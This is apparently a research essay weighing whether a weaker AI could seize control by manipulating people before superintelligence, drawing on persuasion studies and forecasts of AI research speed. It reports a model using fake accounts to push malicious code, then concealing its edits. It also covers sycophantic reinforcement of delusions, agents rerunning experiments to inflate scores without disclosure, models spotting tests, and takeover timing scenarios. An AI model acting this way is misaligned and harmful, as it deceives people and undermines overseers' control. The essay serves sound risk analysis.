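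Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, but they were being paid to use it.

These results suggest that an AI would struggle to win over the public slowly and in secret, as the one in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* plans to. Most people would never hear a subtle message, and users would notice a more forceful one. Outsiders could also catch the AI by regularly asking it the same questions and comparing the answers. A determined company could achieve a larger effect than this experiment found, because Velez and colleagues gave ordinary models an extra instruction rather than training them to persuade. They add that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

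The experiment is less informative about AI systems that act as trusted advisers. A governor who asks an AI which infrastructure bill to sign has already raised the subject, so the AI doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. If the governor hasn't formed a view yet, the AI also doesn't have to argue against one.

### The Reddit experiment

Another covert experiment found much stronger persuasion. Linch recounts that researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to run anonymous accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. In an earlier OpenAI test, contractors rated GPT-4o's written arguments of the same kind, and the model ranked only at about the 78th percentile.

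The accounts used false identities. One posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The forum's users had not agreed to take part in research and could not have known that the personal stories were false. Someone who had suffered abuse might have taken advice from the fictitious counsellor. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash.

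Linch calls the experiment unethical but considers it more realistic because an AI that was trying to take over would not ask for consent either. Laboratory studies forbid many of the tricks a real manipulator would use, so they may underestimate what a model could do. However, r/ChangeMyView is an unusually easy place to change minds. Its users have already decided to listen, and they have to read objections to their view to get any use out of the forum. The experiment therefore included realistic deception but did not test whether an AI could get the attention of people who had not chosen to listen.

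### Why elections look much the same

If AI is this persuasive, political campaigns and intelligence agencies have had good reason to use it, but Tadepalli looked for results of such use and found almost none.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of 2026. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending and lost badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won many people over late in the campaign, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. In its first report on groups that used ChatGPT for covert propaganda, OpenAI rated the spread of five operations on a six-point scale, and none scored above 2. Many of the operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody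 else was replying.

The election results are weak evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and advertisements don't show how well AI persuades in conversation. The propaganda cases may also be unrepresentative, because OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and clumsy ones are presumably easier to catch. A campaign that had chatbots text voters provides better evidence, because it used the method that works best in experiments. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted 100,000 people, about 1,700 would reply, and 170 to 340 would have the long conversations that change minds in the laboratory. Even if a tenth of everyone who replied switched sides, the campaign would gain only 170 supporters.

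*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) splits persuasion into two steps: receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they measure only whether people accept it. According to Simon, the researchers estimate that chatbots would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful but not dramatic. Simon thinks getting people's attention is harder than persuading them.

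People may still pay little attention to politics however good AI models become. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming very little political news even if they use AI for everything else. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to company figures that Velez and colleagues cite. The people who do bring up politics probably have the firmest opinions.

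Outside experiments, persuaders also have to compete with other influences. A participant in an experiment hears one side for 14 minutes and then answers the questions, while a voter also hears from family, television and the other party's chatbot. People's views seem harder to change on subjects they have already heard a lot about. In the US part of a study conducted during real election campaigns, a six-minute conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. That is more than television advertisements usually achieve, but less than half the average effect in the 2025 study, where most of the issues were less familiar to people than Donald Trump was.

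Experiments suggest that people may be easier to persuade when they know they are talking to an AI, so distrust of machines may not explain the gap. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people think an AI's position is fixed, so they see little point in trying to change it, and not defending their own view makes them more open to the other one. It is less clear whether this also happens with subjects that people care about.

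AI has not yet transformed elections partly because it is hard to get voters' attention, but this would be much less of an obstacle for an AI that officials already consult every morning.

### Strangers and friends

Barnes gives an evolutionary reason to expect humans to resist manipulation by strangers. If a few clever sentences from a stranger could reliably get people to give away their food or fight someone else's battles, others would have exploited those people constantly, and they would have left fewer descendants.

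The experiments do not contradict the argument that people evolved to resist persuasion when they have something to lose. They mostly tested persuasion on issues like rail policy, where an ordinary person who is wrong loses almost nothing, so evolution is unlikely to have made people resistant to persuasion about them.

This protection is incomplete, though, because nobody can treat everyone as a stranger. People rely on partners, friends and doctors for advice they cannot check, and would be worse off if they didn't. Barnes suggested that human persuaders mainly lack the time to build such relationships with many people at once, which an AI has. Barnes's benchmark for an AI companion with a spouse's influence was a 50% chance that a given user would form an emotional bond with it within some months.

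The evidence on whether today's systems meet this standard is thin. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports on AISI studies that followed people over time. Participants came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and they became most attached to systems that sought a relationship only moderately. But people who want to talk to an AI won't necessarily do what it says. In the basic income experiment, the covert messages seemed to work better on people who had trusted the chatbot beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 for the others), but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

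### What people would have to give up

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Nobody has yet tested this prediction. The 2026 debating and canvassing experiments may seem to refute it, but they measured hardly any actions that harm the person who takes them. People lose nothing by changing an opinion, and signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email. Donating does cost money, but people give to charity every day without anyone thinking they have been tricked, and these participants were giving away part of a bonus they had only just received.

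A proper test would be hard to run. Researchers would have to let an AI talk people into something they would regret, and an ethics committee would be right to object. Researchers could use larger sums of money and return them afterwards, but participants who suspected this would not act as though the money were at risk.

Even if the prediction is correct, it could offer limited protection, because the mutually beneficial deals Binder describes never require anyone to act against their own interests.

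These experiments also provide no evidence about people in power. The participants were mostly online survey takers and ordinary voters, talking to a system that had no influence over their lives. A defense minister might be harder to persuade, after a career of listening to lobbyists and with staff to check claims. In the experiments that compared AI with human experts, AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0. On the other hand, a minister is short of time and may already rely on AI to summarize documents that nobody else in the office has read.

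The basic income experiment lasted eight weeks, a short time to become someone's confidant, and its chatbot made only occasional remarks about a single policy. None of these studies tested whether people would follow a disastrous recommendation from an adviser that had been right about nearly everything for a year. Nor did any ask participants to risk much. The largest bonus in the petition experiments was £4, whereas an engineer who helped an AI escape from its developer could go to prison.

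## Do AI systems manipulate people when nobody asks them to?

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue for. A weaker system seeking control through people would have to manipulate them without instructions and for its own ends. Skill at persuasion doesn't show that a system would do this. The best evidence on whether it would comes from what AI systems do when their users want something else from them.

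### The AISI incident

In the clearest case, from summer 2026, a model tried to get a software maintainer to accept malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, gives the details.

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. An agent had to get into a network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, to find out the most they could do. It gave the agents no instructions about whether to deceive anyone.

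In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed a change containing malicious code to an open-source project. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created fake accounts to urge one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

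On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no harm, but says that in several cases it was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. The legal news service Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to advertise powerful models. It is hard to believe that AISI staged its incident for this purpose, because it sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate.

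The fake accounts failed even though AI now argues more persuasively than expert humans in text experiments. Unlike most participants in those experiments, the maintainer had something to lose by agreeing and could inspect the code.

A similar case occurred outside testing. Anthropic recounts that a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. How much this reveals about the agent's own tendencies depends partly on its owner's standing instructions.

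### What was the agent after?

AISI concludes that Mythos 5 was trying to solve the challenge. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended task. The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

Mythos 5 may not have thought it was deceiving anyone real. In its reasoning, it called the people it targeted "personas", as though AISI had written them into the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the belief that these people weren't real explained the attack. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary to avoid running out of room. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that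 the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged when asked that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it didn't stop. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

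Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It cited the maintainer's use of AI coding tools and openness to contributions, which are common among real programmers, and sometimes the fact that the year was 2026. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to finish the task, though they say this is hard to establish. One possible cause is that training rewarded finished tasks, and so favored reasoning toward whatever conclusion let the model continue.

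Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether the problem was limited to Mythos 5. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
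| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's perfect score is less impressive than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same attitude might have gotten around the obstacles. Among the Anthropic models, those released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs, it stated that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently with real targets.

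Cheating on a task is different from seeking power. An agent trying only to finish a task has reason to deceive only the people in its way, and only until the task is done. If Mythos 5 had already retrieved the data, it would have had no further use for the maintainer. An agent seeking power would try to gain influence that stayed useful after the task. It might have befriended the maintainer, contributed good code for months and asked for nothing until it needed a favor.

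The difference shrinks as tasks get longer. Money and allies help with almost any goal, so an agent with a year to make a company profitable might try to win over regulators without having any goal beyond its assignment. Something like this happened on a tiny scale in the AISI incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents used those accounts. The agents were building up shared resources, though as far as AISI can tell, only to solve the challenge.

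### Influence without a plan

AI systems can also distort people's beliefs when no task requires it. They have many opportunities to do so because people often ask them for advice about their lives. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that about 6% of a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude were requests for such advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs of disempowerment. In the paper's sense, a conversation disempowers someone if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. A Claude model rated the risk of this in each conversation from none to severe. It also looked for signs that it had happened, such as the user expressing regret.

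| Finding | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. The risk also varied by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

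Claude distorted users' beliefs most often through sycophancy and rarely by making things up. Some users believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were conspiring against them, and over dozens of messages Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". It assured other users that they were prophets or divine beings. Users typically asked for this support and then built more elaborate beliefs on it. Some ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators, and most of those who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret.

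The study can't show how many of these people would have held the same beliefs without Claude. It also missed anyone who regretted a decision but never told Claude. In a check on the ratings, the model came within one level of a human rater more than 95% of the time, but this was a fairly lenient test because the scale had only four levels.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, which fits Barnes's warning about rewarding answers that users like. The researchers then tested a model of the kind used to score answers during training, built to give higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless answers. It sometimes gave the more disempowering answer a higher score.

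A system can learn to flatter in this way without having approval as a goal. One that wanted approval would presumably seek it in other ways as well. It might discourage users from talking to a more critical friend, or tamper with the ratings if it could. The main pattern in the Claude conversations doesn't require that goal, because the user supplies the belief and Claude agrees with it.

People may protect an AI system even when it has made no plan to win their protection. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many ChatGPT users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Some users mourned GPT-4o like a friend and campaigned to get it back. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days but later retired it.

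The campaign to keep GPT-4o looked a little like the movement in *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, whose members resist any attempt to switch their AI off. But there is no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to start the campaign. If companies keep the models that users love most, those models will stay in use longer even if none of them is trying to. A misaligned model could exploit this attachment, but it would still have to get its admirers to do something for it, and GPT-4o's admirers mostly wanted to keep talking to it.

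### Persuading on request

It is much easier to test whether a model will manipulate people on request. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test by the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers tell a model to persuade a simulated user of a statement, and a second model judges whether the first one tries. The 600 statements range from "Cake is better than pie" to encouragement to kidnap people for ransom. The test measures only willingness to persuade, so the researchers don't have to expose real people to arguments for terrorism.

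In August 2025, many leading models argued for clearly harmful acts. Even Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, did so in about 30% of cases. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, report that by February 2026 the rate was close to zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Google's Gemini 3 Pro argued for such acts in almost all cases, up from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its rate depended heavily on how much it was set to reason before answering, and was about 90% on the low setting and about 25% on the high one.

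The results were worse for statements that undermine human control, a category that matters more to takeover. An example is the statement that the user should give the AI full access to a computer system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused to argue for such statements only 15–20% of the time, though earlier models had almost never refused.

Compliance with such requests is weaker evidence about takeover than unprompted manipulation, because the person making the request supplies the goal. A model that argues for whatever it is asked to, even kidnapping, has poor safeguards, but it isn't pursuing goals of its own. The main danger is that people will misuse it, although a misaligned AI could also ask it for help.

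Refusals aren't very reassuring either. Mythos 5 could recognise an attack as harmful when asked about it, but still carry it out while working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. FAR.AI's test consists of direct requests, so a model could do well on it and still deceive people during a task.

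### What would a bid for control look like?

A system trying to take control would choose people for their positions, keep cultivating them after its assigned work was over, and try to hide this from its developer. Mythos 5 instead chose a maintainer whose project it thought might help it solve a puzzle, and AISI's security team noticed within days.

Researchers are more likely to catch clumsy behavior than careful behavior, so these cases don't rule out better-hidden attempts. Motivated reasoning could make such attempts harder to find. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, which also involved Mythos 5, the company's automated monitor would probably not have raised an alarm, because the model's reasoning had presented its actions as acceptable.

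In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 deceived strangers to solve a puzzle, which suggests that an AI does not need to want power before it will deceive people. A system that already manipulates people whenever it helps with a task would also do so to gain control over them, if it had a goal that such control would help it achieve. It is unclear whether training on long, open-ended assignments will produce such goals.

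Researchers could test this by giving agents a long assignment in a simulation, along with chances to gain influence over people that would not help complete the assignment. An agent pursuing only the assignment should ignore those chances and stop dealing with people once the work was finished. If agents kept collecting favors anyway, that would be much stronger evidence of power-seeking than anything in the AISI incident. The test would work best on models that can't detect that they are in a simulation, but some of the newest models often can.

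## Which route is more likely, and which would come first?

A weaker system that tries to rule by manipulating people has to succeed before a superintelligence exists, because a superintelligence could stop it or take control itself. The likelihood of the manipulation route therefore depends partly on the order in which AI acquires its abilities.

The best-known prediction about this order is Sam Altman's. In October 2023, he predicted that superhuman persuasion would come well before superhuman general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli also quotes an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk expects "super persuasive super intelligences" to win over a lot of people, possibly including Musk himself. Musk describes machines that have both abilities, while Altman's prediction includes a period when AI is extraordinarily persuasive but still needs people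 to act for it.

Three years later, Altman's prediction looks good for typed conversations, where AI beats expert human persuaders, but worse for broader persuasion, which includes long relationships and building movements. Linch points out that if AI could do much of a marketer's or salesperson's job at a professional level, those industries should have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers did. Instead, they seem to use it about as much as other office workers do.

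Linch still argues that persuasion could soon become superhuman, and that it is central to many of the earliest and most probable routes to takeover. But most of Linch's article was finished before a November report on the speed of AI research. In a note added in December 2026, Linch calls superhuman persuasion "somewhat less likely" to arrive before AI fully automates AI research. This is a modest revision, since Linch does not say that full automation is now more likely to come first.

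### How fast AI research is moving

The November report came from METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research, using data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

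The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a little too broad because much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, unlike choosing a promising research direction.

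Anthropic's own figures are consistent with this. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company said in an August report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because models were doing so well on its most concrete tests that the scores no longer registered improvement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in a private version of the report, Anthropic was less sure that the speed-up was below two, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so later estimates may be even less certain.

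Doubling the pace of overall progress implies a much larger increase in how fast researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if algorithms previously supplied half of the progress, they must improve three times as fast.

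Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labor, and tripling that rate takes nine times as much labor. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's final guess is that AI has multiplied research labor by about ten, as though each researcher could do ten days' work in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12.

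Such self-reports may be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but that this almost certainly overstates their gain in productivity. Cotra's tenfold figure also depends on the assumption about labor and computing power. If labor matters more than assumed, a smaller increase would produce the same acceleration.

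Even so, METR's result surprised professional AI forecasters. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the same team's most aggressive model had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

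Based on several methods, Lifland and colleagues now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather have it alone than the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 (median) |
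| Straight-line projection of AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods all rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If the company's benchmarks or its employees' impressions are misleading, most of the dates will be wrong in the same direction.

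Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be able to automate all white-collar work, meaning it would beat top human experts at virtually every task. Those tasks would include politics and diplomacy. On this forecast, AI could go from mediocre to best in the world at politics in about a year, and it would be superhuman at nearly everything else by the same date, so the period Altman expected would hardly exist.

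### Reasons to expect a slower path

The research group Epoch AI ran a test without humans in the process, and the results were much less impressive. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours each of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method that improved on a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen.

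Fable 5's method did not help. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after correcting for this. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would make their methods look better, and they recognized in their reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns. Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training did better but still failed to match it, which suggests that models have trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

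METR's and Epoch AI's findings can both be true because METR measured people working with AI, while Epoch AI measured AI working alone. AI can save people a lot of time without being able to do their jobs. Anthropic's researchers also have unreleased models and far more computing power than Epoch AI gave its agents. But Epoch AI tested the ability that matters more for a fast takeoff, in which AI must eventually improve itself without waiting for people. Its test covered only one training method, however, and Owen and Bye expect rapid progress.

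In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's report strong evidence for early full automation of AI research, but only moderate evidence that research would then keep accelerating until it produced a superintelligence.

Runaway acceleration requires a feedback loop in which better AI supplies more research labor, that labor increases total research effort, and that effort produces still better AI. Davidson now thinks better AI adds much more labor than he used to. He is less sure how much the labor helps when researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Anthropic's doubling counts against the view that extra labor barely matters without faster growth in computing power, but it doesn't rule out a limit at several times today's pace. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait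 for a new data center.

This distinction matters for manipulation because AI could automate research in 2027 and still take years to reach superintelligence. Linch's revision would then be right, but a weaker system would have plenty of time to build influence.

### A simple timing model

A short calculation shows how the order and speed of progress affect the manipulation route. It uses three lengths of time:

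- *L* (lead): how long before AI of roughly human ability a dangerously persuasive system appears, meaning one persuasive enough to gain control through people.
- *T* (takeoff): how long AI then takes to reach superintelligence.
- *C* (conversion): how long the persuasive system needs to turn influence into control.

The route is open only if

L + T > C

The numbers here and the conversion times below are invented for illustration. Suppose *L* and *T* are each six months in a fast takeoff, which gives the system one year. In a slow takeoff, suppose *L* is two years and *T* is six, which gives it eight. For the AI company, control means choosing the goals of the next system, and that system would do the rest.

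| Plan | Time needed (C) | Fast takeoff (1 year) | Slow takeoff (8 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win over the leaders of an AI company | 9 months | Open, with 3 months to spare | Open, with more than 7 years to spare |
| Become an adviser that a government cannot do without | 3 years | Closed, 2 years short | Open, with 5 years to spare |
| Build a mass movement | 10 years | Closed, 9 years short | Closed, 2 years short |

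The plans that target the fewest people remain feasible in a fast takeoff because they don't have to wait for elections or for the public to hear of the AI. The people running AI companies also use their own models all day, so the system already has their attention.

A weaker system could gain control through people even if Altman's prediction fails and superhuman persuasion does not come first. A trusted adviser mainly needs a record of being right, and the dangerous level of persuasion might be well below Bill Clinton's. *L* could even be negative, if AI matched people at most work before it became dangerously persuasive. The manipulation route would then be open only if takeoff was long enough to make up the difference.

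Beth Barnes used a similar test in her 2021 analysis of AI persuasion, asking whether highly persuasive AI could arrive at least a year before AI that can plan over long periods. She thought it might arrive several years earlier, because persuasion is much easier to train. She also noted that if the gap were short, persuasion by itself would matter fairly little, since people would soon face a strategic AI that could use manipulation as just one of its tools.

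The model treats *C* as fixed, but a system that improves during the gap might need less time than it did at the start. Running more copies would help with some of the work, such as finding suitable people, but trust and promotions take time however many copies there are. If time runs out, a superintelligence with the same goals could still use the unfinished network of supporters.

People can change *T* as well. Linch favors pausing AI development, as do Lifland and colleagues. If a three-year pause began after a dangerously persuasive system was already in use, the fast case would allow four years instead of one, and there would be time for the plan to advise a government. People could use a pause to make AI safer and protect those whom it might manipulate, so this isn't a good argument against one. But delaying superintelligence would not by itself reduce the danger from persuasive systems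 already in use.

A weaker system might also move first without persuading anyone. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that AI agents acting as a swarm could seize the internet within a year, perhaps within six months, unless companies put more time into safeguards. Seizing the internet would not by itself give the swarm control of the world. But if it could also seize an AI company's research, it could influence the next system without having to win over the company's leaders.

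### Two ways of counting persuasion

Barnes treated persuasion as a separate problem when she guessed a tenth, relative to ordinary alignment failure. Because the two overlap, she also suggested that perhaps a quarter of the catastrophes caused by alignment failure would involve significant persuasion across society, and that almost all would involve some deception.

If the risk of catastrophe from alignment failure is 10%, the two ways of counting give different answers:

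| What it counts | Calculation | Result | Relation to the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion as a separate problem | 10% × 1/10 | 1% | In addition to it |
| Alignment failures with a large persuasion component | 10% × 1/4 | 2.5% | Part of it |

Both figures can be right because they cover different cases. The 1% covers cases where no misaligned AI is seeking power, such as a movement that uses AI to lock in its ideology, while the 2.5% covers misaligned systems that manipulate many people in the course of causing a catastrophe. Quoting only the 1% leaves out the cases in which a system manipulates people to take control.

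Neither figure is the probability that a weaker system takes over by manipulating people. The 2.5% includes superintelligences that choose persuasion because it is convenient. If a third of those cases involved a weaker system, its share would be about 0.8%. The remaining 9.2% would not all be superintelligence using force, because some alignment failures involve weaker systems that hack or attack without much persuasion.

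The 2.5% also doesn't measure how much safer people would be if AI could not manipulate anyone. A superintelligence that couldn't persuade people might build weapons instead. If half of the systems counted in the 2.5% would have succeeded another way, removing manipulation would reduce the risk by only 1.25 percentage points. Weaker systems have fewer alternatives, so making people harder to manipulate would probably do more to stop them.

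Barnes's fractions are guesses from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. AI has since become very persuasive in text, sooner than many people expected, and hundreds of millions of people now talk to it, which makes a large persuasion component easier to imagine. But faster research makes it more likely that superintelligence will arrive before most of the slower plans could work.

### What recent risk estimates cover

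In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He gave no number in that remark. He worries that models are learning to game the scores used to train them. That could lead a system to manipulate or overpower the people who assign the scores, so his estimate covers both routes.

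Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (Tom's Hardware, September 2026). His estimate covers a longer period than Christiano's but a narrower outcome. An AI that ruled through loyal politicians and kept its subjects alive would count towards Christiano's estimate but not Hubinger's. If it later built enough robots to do without people and killed everyone, it would count towards both.

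Neither estimate separates the two routes. Readers could easily assume that both estimates concern a superintelligence, because AI takeover is usually pictured that way. ABC News says doomsday scenarios generally fall into two categories: the use of AI by rogue states or criminals, and a self-improving superintelligence that controls people. Neither category includes a weaker system that manipulates people for its own ends.

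Mowshowitz comes closer to an estimate for one route, superintelligent takeover. He thinks everyone will probably die if AI begins rapidly improving itself as early as 2027. This estimate assumes a fast takeoff, in which a weaker system would have little time to cause a catastrophe first. It doesn't cover how likely that takeoff is, and he lists several ways it might not happen, including bottlenecks, mistaken estimates and a decision to stop.

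These warnings also don't mean that the models of 2026 could already take over. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree with Anthropic that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research. They also think those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Long chains and many paths

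Counting the steps in each route may not show which is more likely. A weaker system has to find the right people, win their trust, get them to act, avoid exposure and finish in time, and it could fail at any step. A superintelligence seems to need only to exist and have the wrong goals.

The number of steps in a plan depends partly on how finely someone divides it. A plan with five steps that each have an 81% chance of success works about 35% of the time. If someone splits each step in two, the same plan has ten steps with a 90% chance each, and it still works about 35% of the time. It is a mistake to give every step a similar probability regardless of the step's size. If every step were given an 80% chance, the estimated chance of success would be 33% for the five-step version and only 11% for the ten-step version.

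The superintelligence story also looks short partly because the word "superintelligence" covers several steps. Before such a system can exist, AI has to automate research, the feedback loop Davidson describes has to be strong enough, and computing power must not hold it back for long. Carlsmith tried to write out a similar chain in his six premises.

Both routes require some of the same conditions, such as misaligned AI, and the probability of these conditions has little effect on which route is more likely. Suppose that if AI is misaligned, a superintelligence has a 40% chance of taking over and a weaker system has a 10% chance of doing so by manipulating people. If the chance of misalignment is 30%, the risks are 12% and 3%. If it is only 3%, the risks fall to 1.2% and 0.3%, but takeover by a superintelligence is still four times as likely. People can therefore disagree widely about how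 dangerous AI is and still agree about which route is more likely. The exception is if weaker systems are easier to correct, because misalignment would then be less likely for them than for a superintelligence.

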